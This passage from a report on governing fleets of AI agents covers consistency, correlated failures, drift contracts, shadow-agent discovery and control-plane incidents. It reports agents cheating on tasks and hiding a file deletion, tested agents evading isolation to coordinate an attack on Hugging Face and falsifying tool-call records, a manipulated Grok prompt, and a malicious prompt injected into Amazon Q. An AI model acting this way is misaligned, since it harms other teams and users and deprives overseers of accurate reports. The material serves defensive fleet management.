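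Developers can reduce this randomness by setting a value called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. However, cloud-hosted models still vary somewhat from run to run at that setting, according to *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models handle invented words. One cause is that hardware can round numbers differently each time, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Differences between customers' messages also still cause variation at a temperature of zero.

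Some models are more consistent than others. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on the same opinion questions ten times each. On average, a model disagreed with itself 13% of the time and with other models 22% of the time. Self-disagreement ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Refund decisions have clearer answers than opinion questions, so these figures probably overstate how much a refund agent would vary. But they suggest that a company can choose a model partly for its consistency.

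In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and related versions, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

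The researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models had failed, so a model would probably be more consistent on ordinary questions. They also left out tools so that the results would reflect the model alone. An agent takes many steps, so it has more chances to go wrong, but it can also notice an error message and try again.

Small error rates add up quickly when a company needs every run to succeed. If an agent handles a task correctly 96% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that eight runs all succeed is:

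0.96^8 ≈ 0.72

So an agent that looks nearly perfect in a single trial would fail at least once in eight tries 28% of the time.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. If the agent instead always succeeds on 96% of tasks and always fails on the other 4%, its single-run score is the same, but 96% of tasks succeed in all eight runs. The same configuration then produces the same behavior, including the same mistakes.

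### Copies that fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found that copies of one model tend to fail together. It reports 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another and a program scored both against fixed rules. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one failed.

Having a second copy of the refund agent review the first protects the retailer much less than it would if the two copies failed independently. The Mistral agents each passed about 61% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about 15% of trials, but with the overlap that the researchers measured, the figure is about 37%.

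In a handoff, the second agent may fail partly because it received bad work from the first. But switching the second agent to a different model weakened the association between the two agents' failures, so the shared model was part of the cause. Choosing a model from another company brought no significant further reduction. A retailer that wants a useful reviewer should run it on a different model from the agent it reviews, and should measure how often both fail on the same tickets.

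Shared mistakes do have one advantage for fleet management, since a single fix to the prompt can remove the same mistake from every copy.

### Changing the model

An organization can keep the prompt and tools fixed and still get very different behavior if it changes the model. The safety company Gray Swan tested 20 models on how often their agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

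OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter a lot. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

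Some applications switch to a backup model when the main one is overloaded, and even a small share of tasks on the backup can produce most of a fleet's violations. If 95% of tasks went to a model that cheats 0.8% of the time and 5% to one that cheats 62.8% of the time, the overall rate would be 3.9%, and the backup would account for about four fifths of the cheating. The scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat, so the real rate on refund tickets would probably be much lower, but the backup could still cause most of the cheating. The retailer should approve and test its backup model as carefully as its main one.

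### Updates to the same model

Updates can also change behavior when the product name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on one set of questions about whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The paper also reports evidence that the June version was worse at following users' instructions, which would matter more to a company that relies on its prompt.

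Newer versions can also improve. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, at 8.0% on the cheating test, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two models may differ in size and purpose as well as age, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an update, but it shows how much a company's results could change when it moves to a newer model from the same supplier.

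An organization can delay such changes by requesting an exact version, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, and the organization then has to test again. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their reliability certificates to the model versions, task mix and agent arrangement that they tested.

The hosting service can also change behavior without changing the prompt's hash. In Bhardwaj's experiments on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a content filter reacted to words such as "prohibited" in the compliance rules. It blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate financial-advice sessions until Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter.

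### Long sessions

When a session begins, the system prompt may be most of what the model reads. Suppose the refund prompt has 1,500 words and each step adds 500. After 200 steps, the prompt is about 1.5% of the input. Nobody has edited it, but the model's output now also depends on a long record of complaints, tool results and the agent's own earlier replies. Bhardwaj cites work by Rath (2026) that found that systems of several agents deteriorated measurably over long interactions.

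Bhardwaj proposes to control this drift with a behavioral contract. The contract lists what must be true before the agent starts, which rules it must follow throughout, what it may do, and how to correct it after a minor violation. Software checks the agent at each turn and, if necessary, prompts it again to correct its behavior.

The software also computes a drift score, D, between 0 and 1. By default, 60% of the score measures how far the agent falls short of the rules. The other 40% compares the agent's mix of actions with the mix in a reference session where it behaved correctly. Bhardwaj models the score with this equation:

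dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which behavior drifts without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. When the drift score D is small, α is larger than the correction γD, so the score rises. The correction grows with D until the two balance at D = α/γ. If an agent drifts by 0.02 per turn without correction and γ is 0.1, its average score settles at 0.2. Doubling γ would halve that.

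The mathematics is standard, but the bound holds only under three assumptions. The first is that the drift rate stays constant, although a prompt's share of the input shrinks during a session. The second is that the correction grows in proportion to the drift, which requires software that detects the drift and a language model that responds to the correction. The third is that the noise follows a normal distribution, so the mathematical model leaves out sudden changes, such as an attacker's message that redirects the agent in a single turn.

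The experiments give the theory weak support. Bhardwaj ran four models for 12 turns, which is short for an agent that may work all day. The average drift score stayed below 0.2 for every model, but the scores didn't level off as the equation predicts. GPT-5.2 stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. After correction, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every time, but Mistral Large 3 recovered in only 17% of cases.

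A separate experiment raises a more serious doubt. Bhardwaj removed the contract's recovery mechanism and ran new six-turn sessions. According to the theory, drift should have increased, but average drift was the same with and without the mechanism for all four models. The sessions may have been too short to show a difference, but the result gives no evidence that the contract kept drift low.

The score can also miss changes that matter. Suppose a refund agent's actions are normally 50% order lookups, 30% refunds and 20% emails, and one copy shifts to 40%, 40% and 20%. That copy issues a third more refunds, but the part of the score that compares actions rises by only about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the copy keeps the usual mix but refunds the wrong customers, that part doesn't change. The retailer would do better to track a few outcomes directly, such as the share of refunds outside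 the 30-day limit, and compare them early and late in a session.

### Copies that influence one another

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports these figures. The three wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an independent evaluator.

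A mistake in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, where some agents assigned work to others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned work but expected it to help the group.

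The agents ran on several different models, so they didn't share one configuration, but the incident is still relevant because an agent's conduct depended on what other agents had written. A test of one isolated agent would have missed this, since most of the group's projects required many agents to share information. Such incidents also show that violations don't always occur independently. A fleet can have a low, steady rate of violations for weeks and then hundreds in an afternoon.

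The setting was unusual because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, and the main model was an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent. A refund copy with three tools has far less opportunity to do harm. But refund copies may still read one another's notes on customer accounts, so the note about loyalty-card members could spread through the fleet unless the retailer restricts where copies can write.

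Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified some tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the cases they saw were small, but they warn that they may have missed more sophisticated ones. An organization that judges its agents only by what they appear to have done could therefore be wrong.

### A behavior test for the whole fleet

A fixed configuration narrows the range of an agent's behavior, often by a lot, but doesn't fully determine it. Traugott and Brown separated a server's contents from its behavior for a similar reason, and the gap between configuration and behavior is much wider for agents. Locking and repairing settings is still worthwhile because it removes many differences and makes the remaining ones easier to study, but the organization has to test behavior separately.

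Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that uses synthetic tests and records of live runs to check whether agents stay within their declared capabilities. Fleet operators also need to know why agents with the same configuration behave differently, since run-to-run randomness and accumulated memory need different fixes.

The retailer could prepare 200 test tickets and a copy of its order, payment and email systems that moves no real money. The tickets should resemble real ones and include rare types, such as recalled products, and some with planted instructions. Before the test, staff write down which outcomes are acceptable for each ticket. Two copies of the agent may take different steps and both be right, so the test should judge only the outcome and any forbidden actions.

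Copies of the agent then handle every ticket eight times under each of five conditions:

| Condition | What a difference from the baseline suggests |
|---|---|
| New copies with the approved configuration | This is the baseline, and it shows ordinary variation between runs |
| Duplicates of live copies, with their memory | Memory or an unrecorded setting has changed behavior |
| New copies that receive the ticket late in a long session | Behavior changes as the session grows |
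| New copies on a proposed model version | The update changes behavior |
| Groups of copies that can read one another's notes | Copies influence one another |

This takes 8,000 runs. At ten tool calls per run, that is 80,000 calls, about 8% of what the live fleet makes in a day. The long sessions and the groups would add more calls, but the retailer could still repeat the test before every change of model or prompt.

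A program should score the results using the test systems' own records, such as payments made and emails sent. Where scoring a ticket requires judgment, such as whether a reply was misleading, a person can review a sample.

The retailer should also check whether the failures are scattered across many tickets or concentrated in a few. Suppose 96% of the baseline runs succeed. If about 144 of the 200 tickets pass all eight times, the failures are scattered, and rewording the prompt may not help much. A limit in the payment system or a check on each action would be more useful. If 192 tickets pass every time and the other eight fail every time, someone can read those eight, correct the prompt or the tool, and run them again.

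Adding tickets usually improves the estimate more than rerunning the same ones. At a 96% success rate, 200 tickets with eight runs each give a margin of error of about one percentage point if all the runs are independent. If the eight runs of a ticket always agree, the margin is almost three points, because the extra runs add no information. A test of this size can detect a substantial change after an update, but it's much too small to rule out a violation that happens once in 10,000 calls. For such rare violations, the retailer still needs limits enforced outside the model and samples from live work.

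## Can an organization find all of its agents?

The retailer can run that behavior test only on agents it knows about. Suppose someone in purchasing wrote a small agent last spring to answer suppliers' emails and never told the IT department. Nobody has locked its settings, limited its access or audited it, because all five views start from a list of agents that doesn't include it.

An organization can probably find most of the commercial agents on machines it manages. It is much less likely to find the scripts its staff write for themselves, and it can't tell from its own list how many of those are missing.

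### How agents escape the inventory

Many unlisted agents run on employees' laptops. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server. Some of those servers were missing from their companies' central inventories. Agents that aren't named products are harder to find. A working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python, and Windows may record only that Python ran.

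Software suppliers also add agents to products that a company has already approved. The retailer may have reviewed its customer-records software two years before the supplier switched on an agent in it, and no employee had to install anything. Other agents run in clouds that the IT department doesn't watch. A company might manage its staff accounts through Microsoft while its data team builds agents on Amazon's cloud. Most organizations use several agent platforms, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026).

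Agents can also create scripts, automations and further agents. Canale and Soulis describe how the number of these unapproved items, X, might change from one month to the next:

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X + ρA

Here δ is the share of items that the company removes or people abandon each month, φ is the share of items that are agents, and σ is the number of new items each of those agents creates in a month. A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and each of these employees creates ρ items a month. If σφ is larger than δ, the total number of items keeps growing even if employees stop adding to it.

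In Canale and Soulis's hypothetical example, existing items create 10% more each month while 5% disappear, so the total doubles in about 14 months even if employees add none. If the company raises removals to 15%, the total eventually levels off at ten items per employee. Nobody has measured σ, as the researchers acknowledge, and it may be close to zero in most companies today. The model still shows why removal matters. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit security organization, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

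### What each discovery method misses

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint scans | Programs, settings files and connections on managed laptops | Personal laptops, agents in the cloud, and scripts that aren't running during the scan |
| Access grants at the identity provider | Agents that someone connected to company accounts through a service such as Entra | Agents that use a pasted key or an employee's own login |
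| Network traffic | Connections to known AI services | Models that run on the laptop itself, and laptops whose traffic bypasses the company's network controls |
| Cloud registries | Agents built with the agent services of connected cloud accounts | Accounts nobody connected, and agents that run as ordinary programs on a rented server |
| Billing records | Model use that the company pays for | Free tools, personal subscriptions, and agents that a supplier includes in its price |

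Endpoint scans can link an agent to a particular machine and user, but homemade agents are hard to distinguish from ordinary developer tools, which behave in much the same way. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands, and so does `npm install` when it downloads software packages and runs their setup scripts. Canale and Soulis built a free scanner for Windows, Agent Detector, and tested it on one workstation. They also made three "behavioural twins", copies of their test agents that contacted an ordinary service instead of an AI provider. Two simple rules based only on connections and commands flagged all three twins and `npm install`.

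Agent Detector also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider. In tests with an ordinary user's rights, it found each of the 12 test agents in most runs and flagged none of nine harmless programs. The test conditions were favorable because the scans ran seconds after each agent started and the researchers had already corrected the scanner using some of the same programs.

The scanner's main weakness was that it could miss agents that kept one connection open. Many AI providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the scanner identifies the providers from Windows' temporary record of recent address lookups. For these agents, that record expired within five minutes, and the scanner could no longer tell which service they were using. An hourly scan would usually miss them.

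Another test agent called Anthropic's model every ten seconds and closed its connection between calls. It appeared in 15 of 40 scans taken at random moments. If the agent worked all day and each scan had the same independent chance of finding it, eight hourly scans would find it at least once 98% of the time. This rate depends on Anthropic publishing addresses reserved for its own service. If a provider shared its addresses with other services, the scanner would also have to catch the agent in the middle of a command, which happened in only four of the 40 scans. Eight scans would then find the agent at most about 57% of the time.

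Network logs may show that a laptop contacted an AI provider but not which program did, so an approved agent and an unapproved script that use the same provider look the same in the logs. Finding agents from network traffic also depends on a catalog of known services. Microsoft's catalog lists more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, and can't identify one that isn't listed.

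A registry such as Microsoft's lists agents in other clouds only after an administrator connects the cloud account, so someone must already know the account exists.

Billing records can reveal such accounts. Joe Logan, chief information officer at the software company iManage, argues in TechRadar's *Govern AI agents before they go rogue* that companies should rely on model logs and cost data instead of what teams report. Mitchell reports that Fleet's product can track model use by tool, user and device. An unexplained $40 charge from a model provider may be the only trace of an agent on a rented server. But free public tools leave no bill, and 70% of employees who used AI at work used such tools, according to a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG that Canale and Soulis cite.

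### Estimating how many agents are missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. An organization can do much the same with two lists of agents. Suppose access grants reveal 400 agents, endpoint scans reveal 300, and 150 agents appear on both lists. The capture–recapture estimate of the total is:

N = (400 × 300) / 150 = 800

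The scans found 150 of the 400 agents with access grants, or 37.5%. If they found the same share of all agents, the 300 agents they found are 37.5% of a total of 800. The two lists together contain 550 different agents (400 + 300 − 150), so about 250 are on neither list. Chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of roughly 70 agents in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the methods are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an agent more or less likely to be on the other. If the methods tend to find the same agents, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. For example, suppose the company has another 500 homemade scripts that neither method can detect. Both lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 800, but the true total is 1,300.

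Estimates like this are probably too low more often than too high. Canale and Soulis found that homemade agents have no product name, installation record or history of their own, so several methods miss the same agents. The retailer should therefore treat 250 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

The estimate can also be too high if the two methods look in different places. Suppose 200 of the 400 agents with access grants run in the cloud, where endpoint scans can't find them, and no other cloud agents exist. The estimate for laptops is (200 × 300) / 150 = 400, and adding the 200 cloud agents gives a true total of 600 instead of 800. An organization should therefore estimate laptop and cloud agents separately.

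Matching the lists is hard because the same agent may appear as "Email helper" in the identity provider's list and as a Python program on a numbered laptop in the scan. If staff miss 30 of the 150 matches, the estimate rises from 800 to 1,000 agents.

A more reliable check is to pick 100 laptops at random and go through each one carefully with its owner. If this turns up 60 agents and the routine scan had found 24 of them, the scan finds about 40% of the agents on laptops. This check doesn't require two independent methods, but it depends on owners being honest, so the company should promise not to punish anyone for what it finds.

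### What surveys found

Surveys of unapproved agents mostly come from companies that sell ways to find or control them. The Cloud Security Alliance ran one for Token Security. BetaNews' *Organizations struggle to manage shadow AI* describes one from Cato Networks, and Dataconomy reports one by Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders. Microsoft published a figure in its Cyber Pulse report. The Melbourne and KPMG survey is the main exception, but it covered AI in general.

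| Survey | Who answered | Finding | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent or workflow in the past year | Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for it and helped write the questions |
| Cato Networks | 600 IT leaders | 61% had found unauthorized AI tools | Cato sells network security |
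| Saviynt and Cybersecurity Insiders, 2026 | 235 senior security leaders at large companies | About 75% had found unauthorized AI tools with unmonitored credentials or elevated access | Saviynt sells identity management |
| Microsoft's Cyber Pulse | 1,725 data security leaders, in 2025 | 29% of employees had used unapproved agents | Microsoft sells agent discovery |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | 48,000 people worldwide | 44% of employees had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies | A university and a consultancy |

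The most relevant figure comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), which reports that 82% of respondents had discovered at least one previously unknown agent or workflow. The announcement's headline misstated this as 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but agents that have been discovered are no longer unknown. The figure also counts a company that found one forgotten script among 2,000 registered agents the same as a company that found 2,000 unknown agents. Organizations that search harder are more likely to discover something, so a high figure could partly reflect better discovery.

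In the same survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. At least half of all respondents must therefore have been both highly confident and among the 82% who had recently discovered unknown agents. Some may have become confident because they found those agents, but an administrator's confidence is not reliable evidence that every agent has been found.

Microsoft's 29% is harder to interpret. The only survey Microsoft mentions in describing its method is of security leaders, so it isn't clear that anyone asked the employees.

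None of these percentages is an estimate of how many agents a typical organization is missing. The closest is another vendor's claim, cited by Canale and Soulis, that security teams see roughly a third of their organization's AI. That vendor studied customers of its own discovery product, who may have bought it because they already suspected a problem.

### Unmanaged devices after more than a decade

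Companies have had tools for managing phones and laptops for well over a decade, but attackers still find devices that aren't managed. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2024* found that in over 90% of ransomware attacks that reached the ransom stage, the attackers had used an unmanaged device, either to get in or to encrypt files remotely.

Microsoft's summary of the report doesn't give the share of devices that are unmanaged, so readers can't work out from it how much riskier those devices are. If 10% of devices were unmanaged and took part in 90% of the attacks, each would be 81 times as likely to be involved as a managed device. If half were unmanaged, each would be nine times as likely.

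The 90% figure also leaves out attacks that defenders stopped earlier. Microsoft credits automatic disruption with a threefold fall over two years in attacks that reach encryption. If that protection works mainly on managed devices, the remaining attacks will mostly involve unmanaged ones. This makes the figure a poor measure of where attacks begin, but it is also a reason to think management works where companies use it.

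Stolen accounts are more prominent in newer figures. The security company Sophos found that 79% of ransomware attacks start with compromised identities (Davison, 2026, *Compromised identities fuel to the fire that is ransomware*). The two findings are compatible, since an attacker can use a stolen password from an unmanaged machine.

Even a company that sells management software can lose track of its apps and cloud environments, and agents are much easier to create than either. Microsoft had run cloud services for many years before it began a security program that removed 730,000 of its own noncompliant apps and 5.75 million inactive tenants, which are separate customer-style environments in its cloud.

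An unlisted agent can also help an attacker who gets onto the computer it runs on. Microsoft (2026) describes malware called "s1ngularity" that hijacked AI command-line tools already installed on victims' computers and used them to search for passwords and keys. It leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims. A company that doesn't know which laptops have such tools can't quickly tell which to check.

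### Do strict rules drive agents out of sight?

Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents before a company can see them pushes staff toward personal devices and web tools, where the company sees even less. They cite a mathematical model by Bello and Hastings (2026) in which prohibition leaves about as much risk as baseline measures do. Microsoft, which sells secure, approved alternatives, recommends them, according to DQIndia's *80% of Fortune 500 now deploying AI agents, but security lags behind*.

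On the other hand, there is a good argument that strict rules make agents easier to detect. If staff may use any agent they like, the list of products to recognize keeps growing. Agent Detector's catalog covers 39 tools, and its makers say it was already incomplete when they wrote their paper. A company that bans outside AI services can also treat any connection to one as a violation, while a company that allows them has to work out which program made the connection and whether it was approved.

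The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Suppose a company has 1,000 unapproved agents and can see 600 of them. A ban cuts the total to 500, but the remaining users hide their agents better, and the company now sees only 100. It still has 400 agents it can't see, the same number as before the ban. Whether the ban is an improvement depends on what those 400 can access.

Neither side seems to have good evidence from before and after a change of policy. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a public chatbot, but Canale and Soulis give no figures on what staff did afterward. The results of a model like Bello and Hastings's depend on its assumptions about employees. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Providing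 an approved tool evidently doesn't stop everyone from using others, but the survey can't show how many would have used them without it.

A notice is a milder option than a ban. When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the employee the company's policy and prompts them to acknowledge it, but never blocks anything. This should work best on people who didn't know about the policy. Microsoft's discovery tool, by contrast, scans silently, according to the company's guidance for administrators. Either kind of scan is workplace monitoring, since hourly results build up a record of when a person works with an agent. In France, a company with at least 50 employees has to consult its works council before introducing such monitoring.

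The retailer could let staff try new agents freely with public data, but give credentials for customer records or payments only to registered agents. The purchasing employee would then have a reason to register the email agent, if registration takes minutes instead of weeks. This wouldn't help with an agent that uses the employee's own login, so the retailer would still need to scan laptops.

The retailer could also test the effect of its rules by introducing an approved agent in a random half of its departments, and in the other half three months later. Before and after each change, it would inspect a random sample of laptops by hand, because routine scans would also find fewer agents if staff had only become better at hiding them. If the number of unapproved agents fell only where staff had received the approved one, the retailer would have better evidence than either side of the dispute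 has now.

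## Does central control reduce risk or concentrate it?

Once the retailer finds and registers an agent, it can correct that agent within minutes through its control plane. Someone who takes over the control plane, or makes a mistake in it, can harm every registered agent just as quickly.

Central control probably still does much more good than harm on average. Suppose separate teams manage 10,000 instances by hand, and 1% are in the wrong state at any time. That adds up to 36,500 instance-days a year (an instance-day is one instance in the wrong state for one day). A control plane that repairs drift promptly would prevent nearly all of them. It would do as much harm by this measure only if it put the entire fleet in the wrong state for a full day almost four times a year.

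The average leaves out how failures are distributed. If 100 instances are wrong, the other 9,900 can keep working, but if all 10,000 are wrong on the same day, the work may stop entirely or the fleet may do irreversible damage.

### Stryker: attackers with the company's own tools

On March 11, 2026, attackers wiped machines at Stryker through the company's own device-management system. Stryker (2026) confirmed in a letter to customers that the attackers had used Microsoft Intune and that laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers had stopped working. The attackers had reportedly obtained the administrator rights that a mass wipe requires, so Intune carried out the command as designed.

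Accounts of the damage differ widely. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Handala, an Iranian hacktivist group, claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Press reports put the number at about 80,000. In Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Kevin Lobo mentions 40,000 wiped laptops, as well as other computers and phones, but gives no total. The press figure could be consistent with Lobo's, and the attackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

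Stryker also had to correct its early statements. It first reported no malware, but its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had used a malicious file to hide their activity and that the disruption wasn't limited to Microsoft systems.

The company couldn't make products for almost three weeks. MedTech Dive reported that its sales grew 2.6% that quarter, after growing at least 10% in every quarter of 2025.

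A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert about attacks on device-management systems. It confirmed that the attack had affected Stryker's Microsoft environment but did not say how many devices were affected. CISA advised organizations to give each administrator role only the permissions that daily work requires, and to limit which users and devices the role can affect. It also advised them to require phishing-resistant sign-in for administrators, and approval from a second administrator account for high-impact actions, including device wipes, new scripts and changes to administrator roles. If role changes didn't need approval, an attacker with one powerful account could create a second one and use it to approve a wipe.

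An attacker who took over the retailer's control plane might replace the prompt instead of deleting anything, since that would be harder to notice and could keep 5,000 refund agents working for the attacker. The payment system's $100 limit would still apply, provided the same administrator account couldn't change it.

### CrowdStrike: a faulty update to millions of machines

CrowdStrike caused a larger outage with no attacker involved. Its security program runs on customers' computers and reads files of detection rules that the company sends out. On July 19, 2024, one of these files was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million Windows devices around the world, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

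CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that had 21 fields, when the program on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every earlier rule accepted anything in the last field, so the program never had to read it. A rule in the July 19 file required a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

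CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they, too, accepted anything in the last field. The company had written its software for validating new rules assuming that all 21 values would be available. Four earlier rules of the same type had worked in live use, which gave the company false confidence in the next ones.

The most damaging gap was in how CrowdStrike released the file. It released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that detection rules skipped these stages so that they could reach customers quickly. A customer that had stayed a version behind could therefore still receive the faulty file immediately.

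CrowdStrike considered the file to be configuration rather than code. An organization that runs agents could easily make the same distinction, testing each new client release for a week but sending prompt edits to the whole fleet at once.

### Grok: three bad prompts in six months

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. An edit to the prompt that guides its replies can affect conversations across the network.

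In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that say Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. xAI said the employee thought the change would help and didn't ask anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users spotted the new line because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed it. According to eWeek, xAI's reviewers had missed the change.

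On May 14, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced that this time the person had bypassed the review. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and have a team monitor Grok around the clock.

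Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had accidentally brought back old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI didn't describe this change as unauthorized, so a stricter rule about who may edit the prompt might not have prevented it. xAI seems not to have tested the complete prompt that the update would produce.

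Publishing the prompts didn't help much either. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that a line xAI blamed for the July replies had never appeared in the published history, which xAI updated by hand. A public record is much more useful if the system that deploys each prompt also publishes it automatically.

### Amazon Q: a malicious prompt in an official release

In July 2025, a hacker inserted data-wiping instructions into a public release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding assistant to the code editor VS Code. Amazon distributed the release to nearly a million developers, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. That figure probably counts everyone who had the extension, and fewer may have installed the compromised version.

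AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to a GitHub token in the extension's build settings that had inappropriate permissions. Amazon's release process then failed to catch the code the attacker added.

The code ran when a developer opened the extension, and it tried to call Q's command-line agent. A syntax error made the call fail, according to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. AWS said that the incident affected no users. It canceled the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. The attacker's error protected developers, and Amazon shouldn't count it as a control.

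### Approval, signatures and separate roles

Two-person approval means that one person proposes a change and the system won't apply it until someone else agrees. The system has to enforce this itself because people can bypass a review process, as someone did at xAI in May. The second person also needs enough information to judge the change, since an approver who sees only "prompt update 42" will probably approve it anyway. For a prompt edit, that information is the exact words that changed, the number of copies affected and any test results.

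Signing a policy protects it from tampering after approval. The organization signs the policy with a private key, and each client uses the matching public key to confirm that the policy is genuine and unaltered. If the signature is invalid, the client keeps its previous policy. Each policy also needs a version number so that clients can reject an old one that an attacker resends to bring back a flaw the organization has fixed.

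Signing adds little protection if the control plane holds the key and signs whatever an administrator submits, because an attacker who takes over the control plane can then sign a malicious prompt. The retailer could instead require two signatures, one from the team that wrote the prompt and one from a security team that keeps its key on a separate system.

Separate administrator roles limit what an attacker can do with one stolen account. At the retailer, the person who edits the German prompt doesn't need access to the other countries' copies, and neither the editor nor the approver needs permission to raise the refund ceiling. If ten administrators each control 500 copies, an attacker with one of their accounts can reach a tenth of the fleet. A few people usually still need broader rights for emergencies, and their accounts need the strongest protection.

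Each defense would have helped in some of the four cases:

| Defense | Stryker | CrowdStrike | Grok, May 2025 | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval | Probably, unless the attackers controlled two administrators | Doubtful, because the file looked valid | Yes, if nobody could bypass it | Probably, if the reviewer read the code in the final release |
| Signed policy | Only if wipe commands needed a key the attackers couldn't reach | No, the file was genuine | Only if one employee couldn't sign alone | No, if the release process signed automatically |
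| Narrower roles | Yes, by limiting how many devices one account could wipe | No | Yes, if fewer people could edit the live prompt | Yes, the token had too much access |
| Staged rollout | Only if it also limited wipe commands | Yes | Yes, the odd replies were common and easy to see | It would have limited how many developers got the release |
| Automatic rollback | No, the machines had already lost their data | Only for machines that could still start | Yes | Only if the software detected the added code |

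No single defense works in every column. Stryker's case also suggests a simple limit that few people would notice on an ordinary day. If a company normally wipes five lost phones a day, its system could require further approval to wipe more than 50. A control plane for agents could cap how many copies an administrator may delete in an hour.

### Trying a change on a few copies first

In a staged rollout, the control plane sends a change to a small group of agents and compares that group with the rest of the fleet. If the results are acceptable, it sends the change to a larger group, and eventually to the whole fleet.

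Suppose an organization runs 10,000 instances that each handle 20 sessions a day, or 200,000 sessions in total. A new prompt causes a serious fault in one session per 1,000. If everyone gets the prompt at once, the fleet has about 200 faulty sessions on the first day. A trial group of 1% has 100 instances and handles 2,000 sessions. The chance that at least one of them shows the fault is:

1 − 0.999^2,000 ≈ 0.86

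The trial costs about two faulty sessions on average. Larger groups find rarer faults but expose more users:

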